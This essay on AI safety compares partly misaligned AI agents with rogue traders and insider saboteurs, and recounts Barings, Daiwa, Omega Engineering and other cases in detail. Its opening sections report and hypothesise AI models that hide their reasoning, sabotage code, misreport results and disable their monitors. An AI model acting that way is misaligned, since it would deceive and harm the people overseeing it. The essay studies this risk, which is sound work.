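# Rogue insiders as a precedent for damage from locally misaligned AI

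## What does it mean to compare an AI system to a rogue insider?

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or trading firm who trades beyond his authority and hides the positions or losses from his employer. An AI agent with employee-level access is software that an organisation has let into its code, records and email to do work that staff would otherwise do. The two are compared because a rogue trader can ruin his employer without wishing to. He wants to win back a loss before anyone sees it, and in most other respects he does his job. People who worry about AI disagree over whether an AI system could do great damage in a similar way, through one small fault combined with broad access, or whether only a system with a general drive for power could cause a catastrophe.

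### Terms

An *insider* is a person or AI system that is trusted with legitimate access to an organisation's assets and uses it in harmful, unauthorised ways. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) gives a similar definition of a human insider as anyone who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could harm it, and says the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Official usage is less settled. Britain's National Protective Security Authority used to reserve the word for people who exploit their access or intend to. Since 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge, and it calls the dangerous minority "insider threats". American definitions collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) also count harm that an insider does unwittingly. Under those definitions,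 a careless clerk is an insider risk, and so is a model that makes a mistake. Discussing the dispute over AI motives requires the narrower sense, since nobody doubts that a mistake can do harm without a motive.

*Access* means the systems, money, information, people and physical places that an agent may use without breaking in. Pistillo and colleagues also count an insider's special understanding of the organisation as access, since it can reveal weaknesses in the organisation's procedures.

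*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Saying that a system "pursues" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risk of AI systems seeking power, uses "motivations" to mean the criteria by which a system chooses among plans, and that sense is enough for the comparison. Martin and Mercer are more cautious in discussing a language model that traded on an insider tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They hold that one can explain this behavior without supposing that the model intended to deceive as a person would.

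Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since defined misalignment in terms of particular situations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition from the company's August 2026 report, which makes misalignment a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have). The definition excludes honest mistakes. It therefore makes little sense, under this definition, to call a model misaligned without saying in which situations.

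An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send email, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so the agents in a department may all be copies of the same model.

### Two senses of "local"

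Misalignment can be partial in two ways, and it is easy to run them together under a word like "local".

A *narrow motive* has one limited object, such as hiding a loss, but it may be active all the time. A trader who hides a loss has to keep hiding it every day, including when the auditors come. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a possible counterpart in AI. It suggests that present models tend to seek the appearance of having done a task well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. This aim is also limited, but it would apply across many kinds of task. Redwood presents this as speculation, though, and attributes much of the behaviour to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, so "motive" may be too neat a word for it.

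*Context-dependent misalignment* is limited in a different way, because the model has the goal only in some situations. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, defines it as a model taking on a dangerous goal in a narrow subset of its interactions, where the model would neither further nor hide that goal in other situations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also allows for a system in which some contexts activate undesirable or longer-term goals and others activate benign, short-term ones.

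Anthropic contrasts this with a *coherent misaligned goal*, which could lead a model to commit potentially catastrophic sabotage. Such a goal would motivate the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. The model would act flexibly in very different situations and would take opportunities to keep anyone from discovering its goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model might routinely check whether a high-stakes task offers a chance to disable the systems that monitor it. In another, it might repeatedly misreport research results by small amounts until its developers put unwarranted trust in a safeguard that it later exploits.

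Anthropic has kept revising the distinction. In April 2026, its assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described a spectrum from a single misaligned agent driving most of the model's behavior to misalignment that appears only in response to one unique prompt, and then only with low probability. Its rough measure of coherence was the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, supposing researchers could see every such computation. By August, the company had separated coherence from pervasiveness. In Zvi's paraphrase, misalignment is coherent if the model is working towards some goal, and pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs. A model could then be both coherent and context-dependent, with a clear goal that it holds only some of the time.

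The rogue trader doesn't fit neatly into the February scheme. His goal is very small, but he pursues it day after day and hides it from others, which are signs of coherence. A closer human analogy for context-dependent misalignment would be someone who is dishonest only when drunk and does nothing to cover it up when sober. A banking case may therefore be a precedent for one kind of partial misalignment but offer little evidence about the context-dependent kind.

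### The view under challenge

Many arguments about AI catastrophe concern a general drive for power. The reasoning, known as *instrumental convergence*, is that resources, influence and freedom from correction are useful for almost any goal, so a system with nearly any long-term goal of its own has some reason to want them. It does not follow that a system without such a drive cannot do the worst kinds of harm.

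The inference starts from the premise that a catastrophe requires a sustained plan, in which the AI system gathers resources, weakens whatever might stop it, and hides its purpose until it finds an opening. These steps would occur in different situations, perhaps weeks apart and in different instances of the system. A misaligned drive that is active in only some situations cannot sustain such a plan, because an instance without the drive would have no reason to take the next step and may well report the previous one. On this argument, a developer with good evidence against a coherent misaligned goal has dealt with the catastrophic risk, and only smaller accidents remain.

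No single writer seems to have made the argument in this form, but several have made parts of it. Carlsmith comes closest, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He lists conditions an AI system must meet before it seeks power in the way that standard loss-of-control scenarios describe. One is "adequate execution coherence", which means the system must carry out the plan it chose and not drop or undermine it for other priorities. Another is a long enough time horizon. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to hack its way to more computing power, even if that would be useful. Carlsmith offers these as conditions for the central cases and does not say that a system that fails them is safe.

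AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar point, that a system that is not a coherent agent can tend to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to pursue it. Anthropic's April assessment also associates coherence with severity, partly because a coherently misaligned model could take a small action now to enable something more consequential later.

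There is also some experimental support. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how much of a model's error on a task comes from scatter between repeated attempts and how much from a lean in one direction. The effect of scale varied between experiments, but in several settings larger, more capable models made more scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more agnostic. He writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that blackmail or sabotage by a model may already be malign, but that it remains unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining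 human control an enduring goal.

### The argument from precedent

According to the argument from precedent, we would still have reason to worry even if no AI system ever developed an enduring goal of that kind. The argument has five steps.

1. An agent can cooperate in almost everything it does and still hold one harmful motive.
2. Where agents like this have had broad access, such motives have sometimes caused harm out of all proportion to the motive.
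3. Organisations are giving AI systems access of the same kind.
4. AI systems may have harmful drives that are limited in their object or in the situations that bring them out.
5. So the lack of a general drive for power in an AI system does not show that the harm it does will be small.

The first two premises rest on human history. The usual example is Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses of about £800 million bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. Other examples include saboteurs and spies.

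Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War, and that the department's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Anthropic wrote in its February report that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security work, both with and without a human operator. In the same report, Anthropic judges that sabotage with catastrophic consequences would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do. The likelihood would also depend on monitoring and on how far the models had dangerous goals, including intermittent ones.

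Premise 4 is only a claim about what may be true. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. Anthropic argued in February that dangerous context-dependent misalignment is uncommon in its own model, if it exists at all, but conceded that its case for this was somewhat weaker than its case against coherent goals.

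Someone can accept this conclusion and still think that a power-seeking system would be far more dangerous than a partly misaligned one, or that catastrophe from either is unlikely. The opposing view is about catastrophe, and Carlsmith's scenarios end with humanity permanently disempowered, whereas premise 2 is about harm out of proportion to a motive. The ruin of a bank is plainly harm of that kind, but it is far less severe than what Carlsmith describes.

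### Who has drawn the comparison

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer came to the comparison from personnel security, which involves vetting and monitoring the people an organisation trusts. They set it out in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, and later that year in *I'm Sorry Dave*. They complain that personnel security practitioners mostly do not think about AI, and that AI experts mostly do not think about insiders.

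Sources disagree about how close the analogy is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls a scheming AI (one that deceives its overseers for its own ends) only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy precise, arguing that the most dangerous human insiders are people who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power could do the most harm. This disagreement over which human insiders are most dangerous matters for AI because a model that came out of training slightly misaligned, like a rogue trader, has no outside handler.

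In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argued to the US government that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They also pointed out that most of the official rules on insiders refer to persons.

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) compares AI workers with two groups that a large technology company has to secure itself against, its users and its engineers. Users are numerous and need little access, so the company restricts them with fixed automated limits. Engineers are fewer but need wide access, so the company relies on colleagues to review their code and approve their sensitive commands. Shlegeris expects AI workers to combine the hard parts of both problems, since they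 will need an engineer's access and will outnumber the people watching them. In his experience, security staff at AI companies tend to think of AI workers as outsiders. One reader replied that the whole framing is mistaken, because AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and has no intent.

The comparison with rogue traders in particular comes from a 2026 essay by Q McCallum, which O'Reilly republished. McCallum says little about the agent's goals and worries that errors will grow undetected until they threaten the firm, as they did over three years at Barings. For example, an agent could keep entering nonexistent sales orders until a budget review or an investor's checks forced someone to compare the records with reality. McCallum observes that more firms are exposed to this risk than to rogue traders, who work in investment banks, because companies in every industry will deploy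 agents.

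## How could one trader ruin a bank?

Barings, the bank in McCallum's comparison, was Britain's oldest merchant bank. It had helped the United States pay for the Louisiana Purchase in 1803, and in the 1990s its clients included the Queen. On 26 February 1995 it went into administration, a form of bankruptcy, because Nick Leeson, the head of its futures office in Singapore, had lost far more than the whole group's capital.

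The official inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised its findings for the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). The investigators could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he declined to take part and legal obstacles kept many of the Singapore documents from them. Much of the detail about his methods comes from a separate report by inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry.

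### Two jobs and a hidden account

Barings sent Leeson, a clerk from its London office, to Singapore in 1992 to run the back office, the staff who record trades and settle payments. He soon became head trader as well. According to *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek's study of his trading, the bank saw no need to separate the two jobs because Leeson and his staff were only supposed to carry out orders from other Barings companies on behalf of clients. But by early 1993 he was also handling trades that Barings made with its own money. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that he give up the back office, but Barings did not act on the advice.

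Leeson's main authorised trade was arbitrage in futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a future date. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices, traded in both Osaka and Singapore, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy in the cheaper market and sell the same amount in the more expensive one. A fall in the index would cost him money on one exchange and earn it back on the other, which left a small profit and very little risk. The profit on each contract was small, so the volumes had to be large, and nobody in London found large volumes suspicious for that reason.

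In fact he was betting on which way prices would go. He put the bets in account 88888, which he opened on 3 July 1992, two days after the Singapore office began trading. It was officially an error account, which traders use to collect small mistakes and clear them by the end of the day. Within about a week he had told staff to change the office's software so that it left the account out of its reports on market activity.

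Brown and Steenbeek describe how he then used his control of the records. About thirty seconds before the market closed, he would make offsetting trades that moved risky positions out of the accounts London could see and into 88888. His office later altered the prices of these transfers, which created profits in the visible accounts and equal losses in the hidden one. He also had his staff record trades that had never happened and reverse them the next morning.

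Leeson's false profits and hidden losses grew together. Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss*, reads the official report as showing that Leeson never made any money from trading in Singapore. Yet the group that included his activities reported a 1994 operating profit five times what Barings had planned. One of his superiors called him a "turbo arbitrageur", and the bank was about to pay him a £450,000 bonus.

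The hidden loss grew from about £2 million at the end of 1992 to more than £20 million a year later and more than £200 million at the end of 1994. The 1994 figure was slightly more than the profit Barings reported for that year before tax and bonuses. When the bank collapsed eight weeks into 1995, the loss was £827 million.

### Where the cash came from

False records can hide a loss from an employer, but they can't pay an exchange. A futures trader does not put down the full value of a contract. He deposits a fraction of it, called *margin*, and if prices move against him the exchange demands more, in a *margin call*. This arrangement gives him *leverage*, meaning that he can hold a position much larger than the money he has put in. Suppose the margin is 5 per cent. A deposit of £5 million then supports a position of £100 million, a 5 per cent fall in the price costs as much as the entire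 deposit, and a 10 per cent fall costs twice as much. (These figures are only an illustration.)

Margin calls should have exposed Leeson early, because a losing position needs real cash. He dealt with them partly by making his positions look smaller. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from the Singapore report in which a client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000. The exchange charges margin on both, so Barings owes a deposit on 57,000 contracts. Recording a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts in account 88888 makes that account appear to hold only 1,000. The exchange then calculates the amount sold as 4,000, which keeps the difference between purchases and sales at 3,000, and charges margin on 5,000 contracts instead of 57,000.

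Leeson still needed more cash every month, and most of it came from London. He told his superiors, correctly, that arbitrage required deposits at two exchanges at once. He also told them that the Singapore exchange was demanding "advance" margin during the day and that clients in other time zones could not pay quickly enough. London managers generally believed they were lending to clients, and they sent the money without checking the requests against any known trading position. Clarke told the Commons that Barings appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and nobody asked why. By the end, Barings had provided £742 million, more than double its capital.

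Leeson also sold options on the Nikkei to raise cash to support his existing risky position. The buyer of an option pays a fee for the right to buy or sell at a set price, and the seller keeps the fee whatever happens. Leeson sold large numbers of options in pairs, one giving a right to buy and the other a right to sell. He would keep most of the fees as profit if the index stayed near the set price, but he could lose many times what he had collected if it moved a long way in either direction.

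Clarke said the collapse was not caused by the nature of derivatives (contracts such as futures and options, whose value depends on the price of something else), though their gearing, or leverage, let a trader build up big positions more quickly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) similarly says that leverage allowed Leeson to take much more risk, but that his ability to act without authority or detection brought Barings down. It seems better to treat these two factors as multiplying each other, because a manager will usually stop a leveraged trader whose losses are visible, and a trader who hides losses but has little leverage needs much longer to lose a bank's capital.

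### The last eight weeks

If Barings had discovered the losses at the end of 1994, it might have survived. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the group's recorded capital at the time at about £350 million and the hidden losses at a little over £200 million.

On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck the Japanese city of Kobe. The Nikkei fell more than 1,500 points over five days, and Leeson's options lost £68 million. He responded by buying enormous numbers of Nikkei futures, which would pay off if share prices recovered, and by selling futures on Japanese government bonds. By 6 February the index had regained over 1,000 points and he had won back most of what he had lost since the earthquake. When prices fell again, he kept buying.

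Davis calculates that £547 million of the loss came in the last three weeks and £278 million in five days. He puts the worst day at £144 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts it higher, at a quarter of the eventual loss, which would be over £200 million. By either estimate, Leeson lost more that day than in his first eighteen months.

*Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995) describes how bookkeeping problems led to Leeson's downfall. Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, went to Singapore in February and could not reconcile the accounts, one of which was out by $190 million. He tried for over a week to meet Leeson and finally found him on the floor of the exchange on 23 February. They met that evening. After several difficult questions, Leeson excused himself, said he would be back shortly, and left the country. He faxed his resignation the next day from a hotel in Kuala Lumpur.

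Closing out Leeson's positions raised the total loss to £927 million. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1 and put in £660 million to restore the bank's capital. Leeson pleaded guilty to fraud in Singapore and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison.

The damage could have spread further. After the collapse, the Singapore exchange doubled the margin it required on Nikkei futures. Several American firms that settled trades there threatened not to pay, because they feared that the exchange would use their money to cover Barings' losses. As Kuprianov explains, if they had refused, they would have forfeited their positions and the exchange would have faced a series of defaults. The Monetary Authority of Singapore promised the firms that their deposits were safe, and they paid.

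### Why a hidden loss grows

A trader who admits a loss can close the position, take the blame and start again from zero, but one who hides it has to win back the whole amount to be safe. If he is £20 million down and makes £5 million, he still has £15 million to hide. Ordinary trading profits are too small to recover the loss quickly, so he makes larger bets.

He also has less to fear from a bigger loss than his employer does. Discovery would probably end his career whether he has lost £20 million or £200 million. A recovery would save him, while the bank would bear most of any further loss. Brown and Steenbeek also cite psychological research which found that people will take greater risks to escape a loss than to secure a gain.

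The simplest way of raising the stakes is to double them. Suppose a gambler bets £1 on a fair coin and doubles the bet each time he loses. As soon as he wins once, he has recovered everything and is £1 ahead. If he loses £1, £2 and £4 and then wins £8, for instance, his profit is £1. The danger is a long run of losses. Ten in a row have a probability of

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or slightly less than one in a thousand, and they cost

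£1 + £2 + £4 + … + £512 = £1,023.

To carry on, he would need to bet £1,024, all to finish £1 ahead.

If he has to stop after ten losses, his average result is exactly zero:

(1,023/1,024 × £1) − (1/1,024 × £1,023) = 0.

Doubling has exchanged frequent small losses for a rare one more than a thousand times as large as his usual gain, without improving his odds. The chance that at least one round has ended in ten straight losses grows as he starts new rounds, and reaches one half after about 710.

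Meanwhile his record looks excellent, because he makes a profit in 99.9 per cent of rounds. Anyone who checks it before the bad run will see steady returns. Brown and Steenbeek regard this as the main danger of doubling. A firm may mistake the trader for a skilled one and give him more money, so he is trading with much more by the time he fails. At Barings the record was even more misleading, because Leeson could report a profit when he had lost money.

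A real gambler eventually runs out of money, or the casino refuses the bet. A trader who hides his bets avoids refusal, because nobody who could refuse knows what the bets are. Barings was also willing to send its trader cash, so he took longer to run out of money.

### Did Leeson double his bets?

In his memoir *Rogue Trader*, Leeson writes of 1993, "I traded harder and harder, risking more and more", and recalls being convinced that doubling up would pay off. That July a rising market turned a hidden loss of £6 million into a profit. He writes that he was so happy that night that he thought he would never go through such tension again, but on the Monday morning he used account 88888 again. A memoir by a convicted fraudster is weak evidence about his motives, but the sequence fits what Brown and Steenbeek report from other sources, that he always recovered his losses until October 1993,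 by which time doubling up had worked for more than a year.

Brown and Steenbeek also used market data to test whether Leeson was doubling. If he was, trading volume should rise after days on which he lost money, with no similar rise after days on which he gained. Leeson lost when the Nikkei fell or Japanese bonds rose, so they measured the previous day's move as the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on bond futures. From July to October 1994, they found no significant relationship between this measure and the volume of Nikkei futures traded in Singapore. From November 1994 until the bankruptcy, volume rose significantly after bad days, while good days had no significant effect. For each percentage point that prices had moved against Leeson, the market traded about 4,400 more contracts the next day, on a base of roughly 26,000.

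This evidence has limits. The figures cover everyone who traded on the exchange, and Brown and Steenbeek conclude only that "someone, probably Leeson" was doubling. Price moves explained just 9 per cent of the variation in volume after bad days. The two researchers found no sign of doubling in the bond futures, which Leeson was also trading heavily.

Their more direct test uses his actual positions from late January to 24 February 1995, taken from the Singapore report. His net position grew exponentially as his losses mounted. He reduced it only when he was ahead of where he had stood on 26 January, and then only modestly. The data therefore support the general pattern that larger losses led to larger bets in the final month, but they do not show that he followed an exact doubling rule.

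Leeson was also worse off than a player in the coin game because the size of his bets could affect the outcome. By 23 February he held 49 per cent of all outstanding Nikkei futures for March, so he could not sell them without pushing down the price he needed to go up. Davis writes that Leeson's tactics were so naive that other traders could anticipate his trades and took advantage.

The most important difference between Barings and a smaller scandal is probably how quickly the losses grew at the end. Brown and Steenbeek cite the Singapore inspectors' estimate that if someone had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the loss would have been about a quarter of the final figure, and Barings could probably have absorbed it. By that estimate, about three quarters of the loss came in the final month, after two and a half years of concealment.

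### Five other traders

Other rogue traders reached similar sums by different routes.

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. He also ran the custody department, which held securities for the branch's customers. When he lost money, he sold securities belonging to customers or to Daiwa and falsified the records to hide the sales. He therefore did not need to persuade a head office to send him cash. The Federal Reserve (1995) drew on his written confession in its charges against the bank.

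Iguchi's losses averaged about $100 million a year from 1984 to 1995. Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that prosecutors counted about 30,000 unauthorised transactions, and that Iguchi took few holidays, never longer than several days. Bank supervisors criticised the branch's controls in 1992 and again in 1993. Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody, but the Federal Reserve had reason to think he still did.

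Daiwa then made things worse by not telling the American authorities about the losses until September 1995, although it had known of them by July. Regulators ended the bank's US business because senior managers and some directors had concealed the losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulators Announce Termination of Enforcement Orders Against Daiwa Bank* (2003). In January 1996, Daiwa agreed to sell its American holdings to Sumitomo Bank (IPS, 1996), but it continued to operate in Japan.

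Yasuo Hamanaka, the chief copper trader at the Japanese trading company Sumitomo Corporation, hid his trades for over a decade. *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, an order from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, traces the losses to Sumitomo's ordinary copper business. Hamanaka and a colleague tried to win the money back with speculative trades, which also lost money. He recorded these trades in personal notebooks instead of the company's books. He also forged his superiors' signatures, which Sumitomo said gave him full authority over copper trading and transfers of funds (Dorman 1996, *Copper-trading king jailed*).

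While Leeson had mostly waited for prices to recover, Hamanaka set out to raise them. At times in late 1995, he and an American copper merchant bought up to 100 per cent of the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses, so anyone who needed copper from there had to pay more. The scheme was profitable while it lasted, but after Sumitomo moved him to another post in May 1996, the price fell from about $2,800 a tonne to below $2,000. His attempt to repair a hidden loss harmed people with no connection to the firm, because copper users around the world had been paying an artificially high price.

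Sumitomo maintained that Hamanaka's superiors had known nothing, and the CFTC made no finding on the point. It is also unclear whether he sought personal gain. At the time of the scandal, the Los Angeles Times' *Copper Markets Brace for an Uncertain Week* noted that nobody had suggested he had enriched himself. The CFTC later referred to indications that he may have profited personally, and Sumitomo sued him over millions of dollars. The Herald reported that the Governor of the Bank of England said there was no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally from his trading. The false profits did bring Leeson bonuses, however.

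The other three cases came to light between 2002 and 2011, when banks had had time to learn from Barings.

| Trader and firm | Loss | Time hidden | Access | How it came out | What became of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa Bank, New York | $1.1 billion | 11 years, to 1995 | Bond trading, custody of customers' securities, influence over the back office | He confessed in writing to the bank's president | Lost its US business; continued in Japan |
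| Yasuo Hamanaka, Sumitomo Corporation, Tokyo | $2.6 billion | More than 10 years, to 1996 | Copper trading; powers that he gained with forged signatures | The company found an unknown bank account, and he confessed | Survived; paid $150 million to settle with the CFTC |
| John Rusnak, Allfirst, Baltimore | $691 million | About 5 years, to 2002 | Currency trading; he entered false options and talked back-office staff out of confirming them | Staff tried to confirm the trades and found they did not exist | Its owner, Allied Irish Banks, survived and sold it in 2003 |
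| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale, Paris | €4.9 billion | About 3 years, to 2008 | Trading in share-index futures; knowledge of the controls from an earlier job in the bank | Control staff asked about a trade, and the supposed other party did not recognise it | Survived after raising €5.5 billion of new capital |
| Kweku Adoboli, UBS, London | $2.3 billion | About 3 years, to 2011 | Trading in exchange-traded funds; he recorded fictitious hedges | He confessed by email after colleagues questioned his trades | Survived; its chief executive resigned |

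Kerviel's case doesn't fit the account of hidden losses very well. At the end of 2007 he was hiding a gain of almost €1.5 billion. Reporting it would have shown his superiors that he had been taking positions far beyond his limits. In January 2008 he built up a new position of about €50 billion, more than the market value of the bank. Société Générale discovered it and sold it off in a falling market, at a loss of about €6.4 billion before counting the earlier gain. A need to recover losses can't explain the scale of his trading. But as in the other cases, concealment allowed the positions to grow until their size alone was dangerous.

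### What the cases have in common

All six traders had legitimate access to markets, so they could commit their firm's money or credit without breaking into anything. They also had varying degrees of power over the records. Leeson and Iguchi had formal authority over staff who should have been checking them. Kerviel had no such authority and relied on knowing which false entries the controls would catch and when.

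Most of these traders had a reputation that discouraged questions. Leeson's reported profits made him a star. The Japanese court that sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison said Sumitomo had looked at the profit he showed and "trusted [him] too much". The concealment had produced some of that trust, because people who believed the false profits took them as evidence of skill.

The traders also needed time, and how much they needed depended partly on leverage. Iguchi took eleven years to lose $1.1 billion. Leeson lost most of his £827 million in a few weeks, but he had first spent more than two years building up the hidden account and a false record of success, and getting people in London used to sending money when he asked. Several of the schemes ended when someone compared the trader's records with a source he did not control, such as a bank account or the other party to a trade. Until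 then, he could keep trying to recover the money, at the risk of making the loss bigger.

These cases are among the best known because the losses were so large, so they are a poor guide to how much a typical rogue trader loses. Of these firms, only Barings failed. Société Générale lost several times as much money but survived because it had far more capital to begin with and investors willing to provide more.

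## What harm have saboteurs and other trusted insiders done?

The rogue traders did mostly financial harm. Other insiders have destroyed records, released sewage into rivers, killed people and passed on secrets, and in several of these cases nobody could repair the damage. Some of them needed only a few hours of access, or even ten minutes, whereas Leeson and Iguchi hid their conduct for years.

### Sabotage

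Tim Lloyd worked for eleven years at Omega Engineering, a New Jersey company that made measuring and control instruments and supplied the US Navy and NASA. He was its only computer system administrator. On 31 July 1996, three weeks after Omega fired him, its central file server would not start. The company had lost about 1,200 programs, including the instructions for the machines that made its products.

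According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (2001), prosecutors argued that Lloyd had planted destructive code while working at Omega and had timed it to run after 30 July 1996. They traced his motive to May 1995, when Omega took away his supervisory job after complaints that he shoved and abused colleagues. In February 1996 he received a smaller pay rise than in earlier years, which they said gave him another reason to expect to lose his job soon. But his review that month rated him 7 out of 10, which meant he often exceeded expectations. A government expert dated the first test of the code to 21 February. If that is right, Lloyd prepared the attack for at least five months while Omega thought he was doing his job well.

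His access also let him remove the backups Omega could have used to recover. According to the government, he alone made the backup tapes, and in June 1996 he told staff to keep their files on the server and make no copies. Investigators later found two of the tapes at his house, wiped. The U.S. Department of Justice put the damage at more than $10 million, and Omega's chief financial officer testified that losses of contracts and profits compounded for years. Omega also laid off 80 people, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*.

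Lloyd's lawyers argued that the deletion could have been an accident or someone else's work, and one witness acknowledged that at least seven employees had the same level of access. The jury convicted him, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because a juror had seen a television report about an unrelated computer virus. The appeals court reinstated the verdict, and Lloyd received 41 months in prison.

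Davis Lu carried out a similar attack more than twenty years later. He had been a software developer since 2007 at a company that The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, a multinational power management firm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, he began sabotaging its systems in 2018, after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 his code was crashing servers and preventing people from logging in. He had also written code that would lock everyone out if the company removed his name from its staff directory. The company removed his name when it dismissed him on 9 September, and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025 a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

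Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter needed much less preparation. The twin brothers worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On 18 February 2025 the company fired both in an online meeting because it had discovered Sohaib's criminal conviction. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges*.

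Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of charges including conspiracy and password trafficking. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

However, the Akhters are a poor example of insiders who otherwise cooperated. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers. Two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint with a federal agency, and gave the password to his brother. Revenge explains the deletions, but the brothers were already abusing their access for other reasons.

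Vitek Boden sabotaged a radio-controlled sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, after spending two years supervising its installation for a contractor called Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement and asked the local council for a job, but the council turned him down in January 2000. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first faults in the system to later that month. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer.

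Boden was driving around the district with stolen company equipment and sending commands to the pumping stations. He did so at least 46 times between 28 February and 23 April 2000, the day police stopped his car, according to Abrams and Weiss in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. They call him the "ultimate insider" because of his knowledge, though he never worked for the council and no longer worked for its contractor. He fits Britain's broad current definition of an insider better than a definition that requires the organisation to trust the person at the time.

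About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Marine life died and a creek turned black. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, cleanup and extra security, and the contractor spent more than A$500,000. The spill was bad for the people living nearby, but it was only about 2 per cent of the sewage the system handled on an average day. Boden was interfering with particular pumping stations, and the council could send workers to operate pumps by hand, although they failed to prevent the overflow.

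A jury found him guilty on 30 counts, including one of causing serious environmental harm, and he received two years in prison. On appeal, the court set aside six of the convictions but did not change the sentence, according to the case history in Queensland Judgments.

Terry Childs harmed his employer, the city of San Francisco, by withholding the passwords to its computer network. He was the principal engineer of the fibre-optic network, which connected the city's departments, and from the spring of 2007 he was the only person who could administer it. In July 2008 his managers told him they were moving him to other work and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. The city could not get into the network for 12 days, until Childs, by then in jail, gave the real passwords to the mayor through his lawyer.

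The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) records no service outages during those 12 days, but the city could not have diagnosed a fault or connected a new department. Childs had also stored the network's settings so that a power cut would erase them, so the city had to postpone electrical maintenance planned for 19 July. An expert estimated that rebuilding the settings would have cost $300,000. The city spent more than that regaining control and checking the network, including $646,000 on outside consultants.

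The court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to repay $1,485,791. Courthouse News reported that he accepted he might owe $380,000 for the lockout itself but disputed the rest, arguing that the later security work had nothing to do with his crime. The appeal court rejected this argument.

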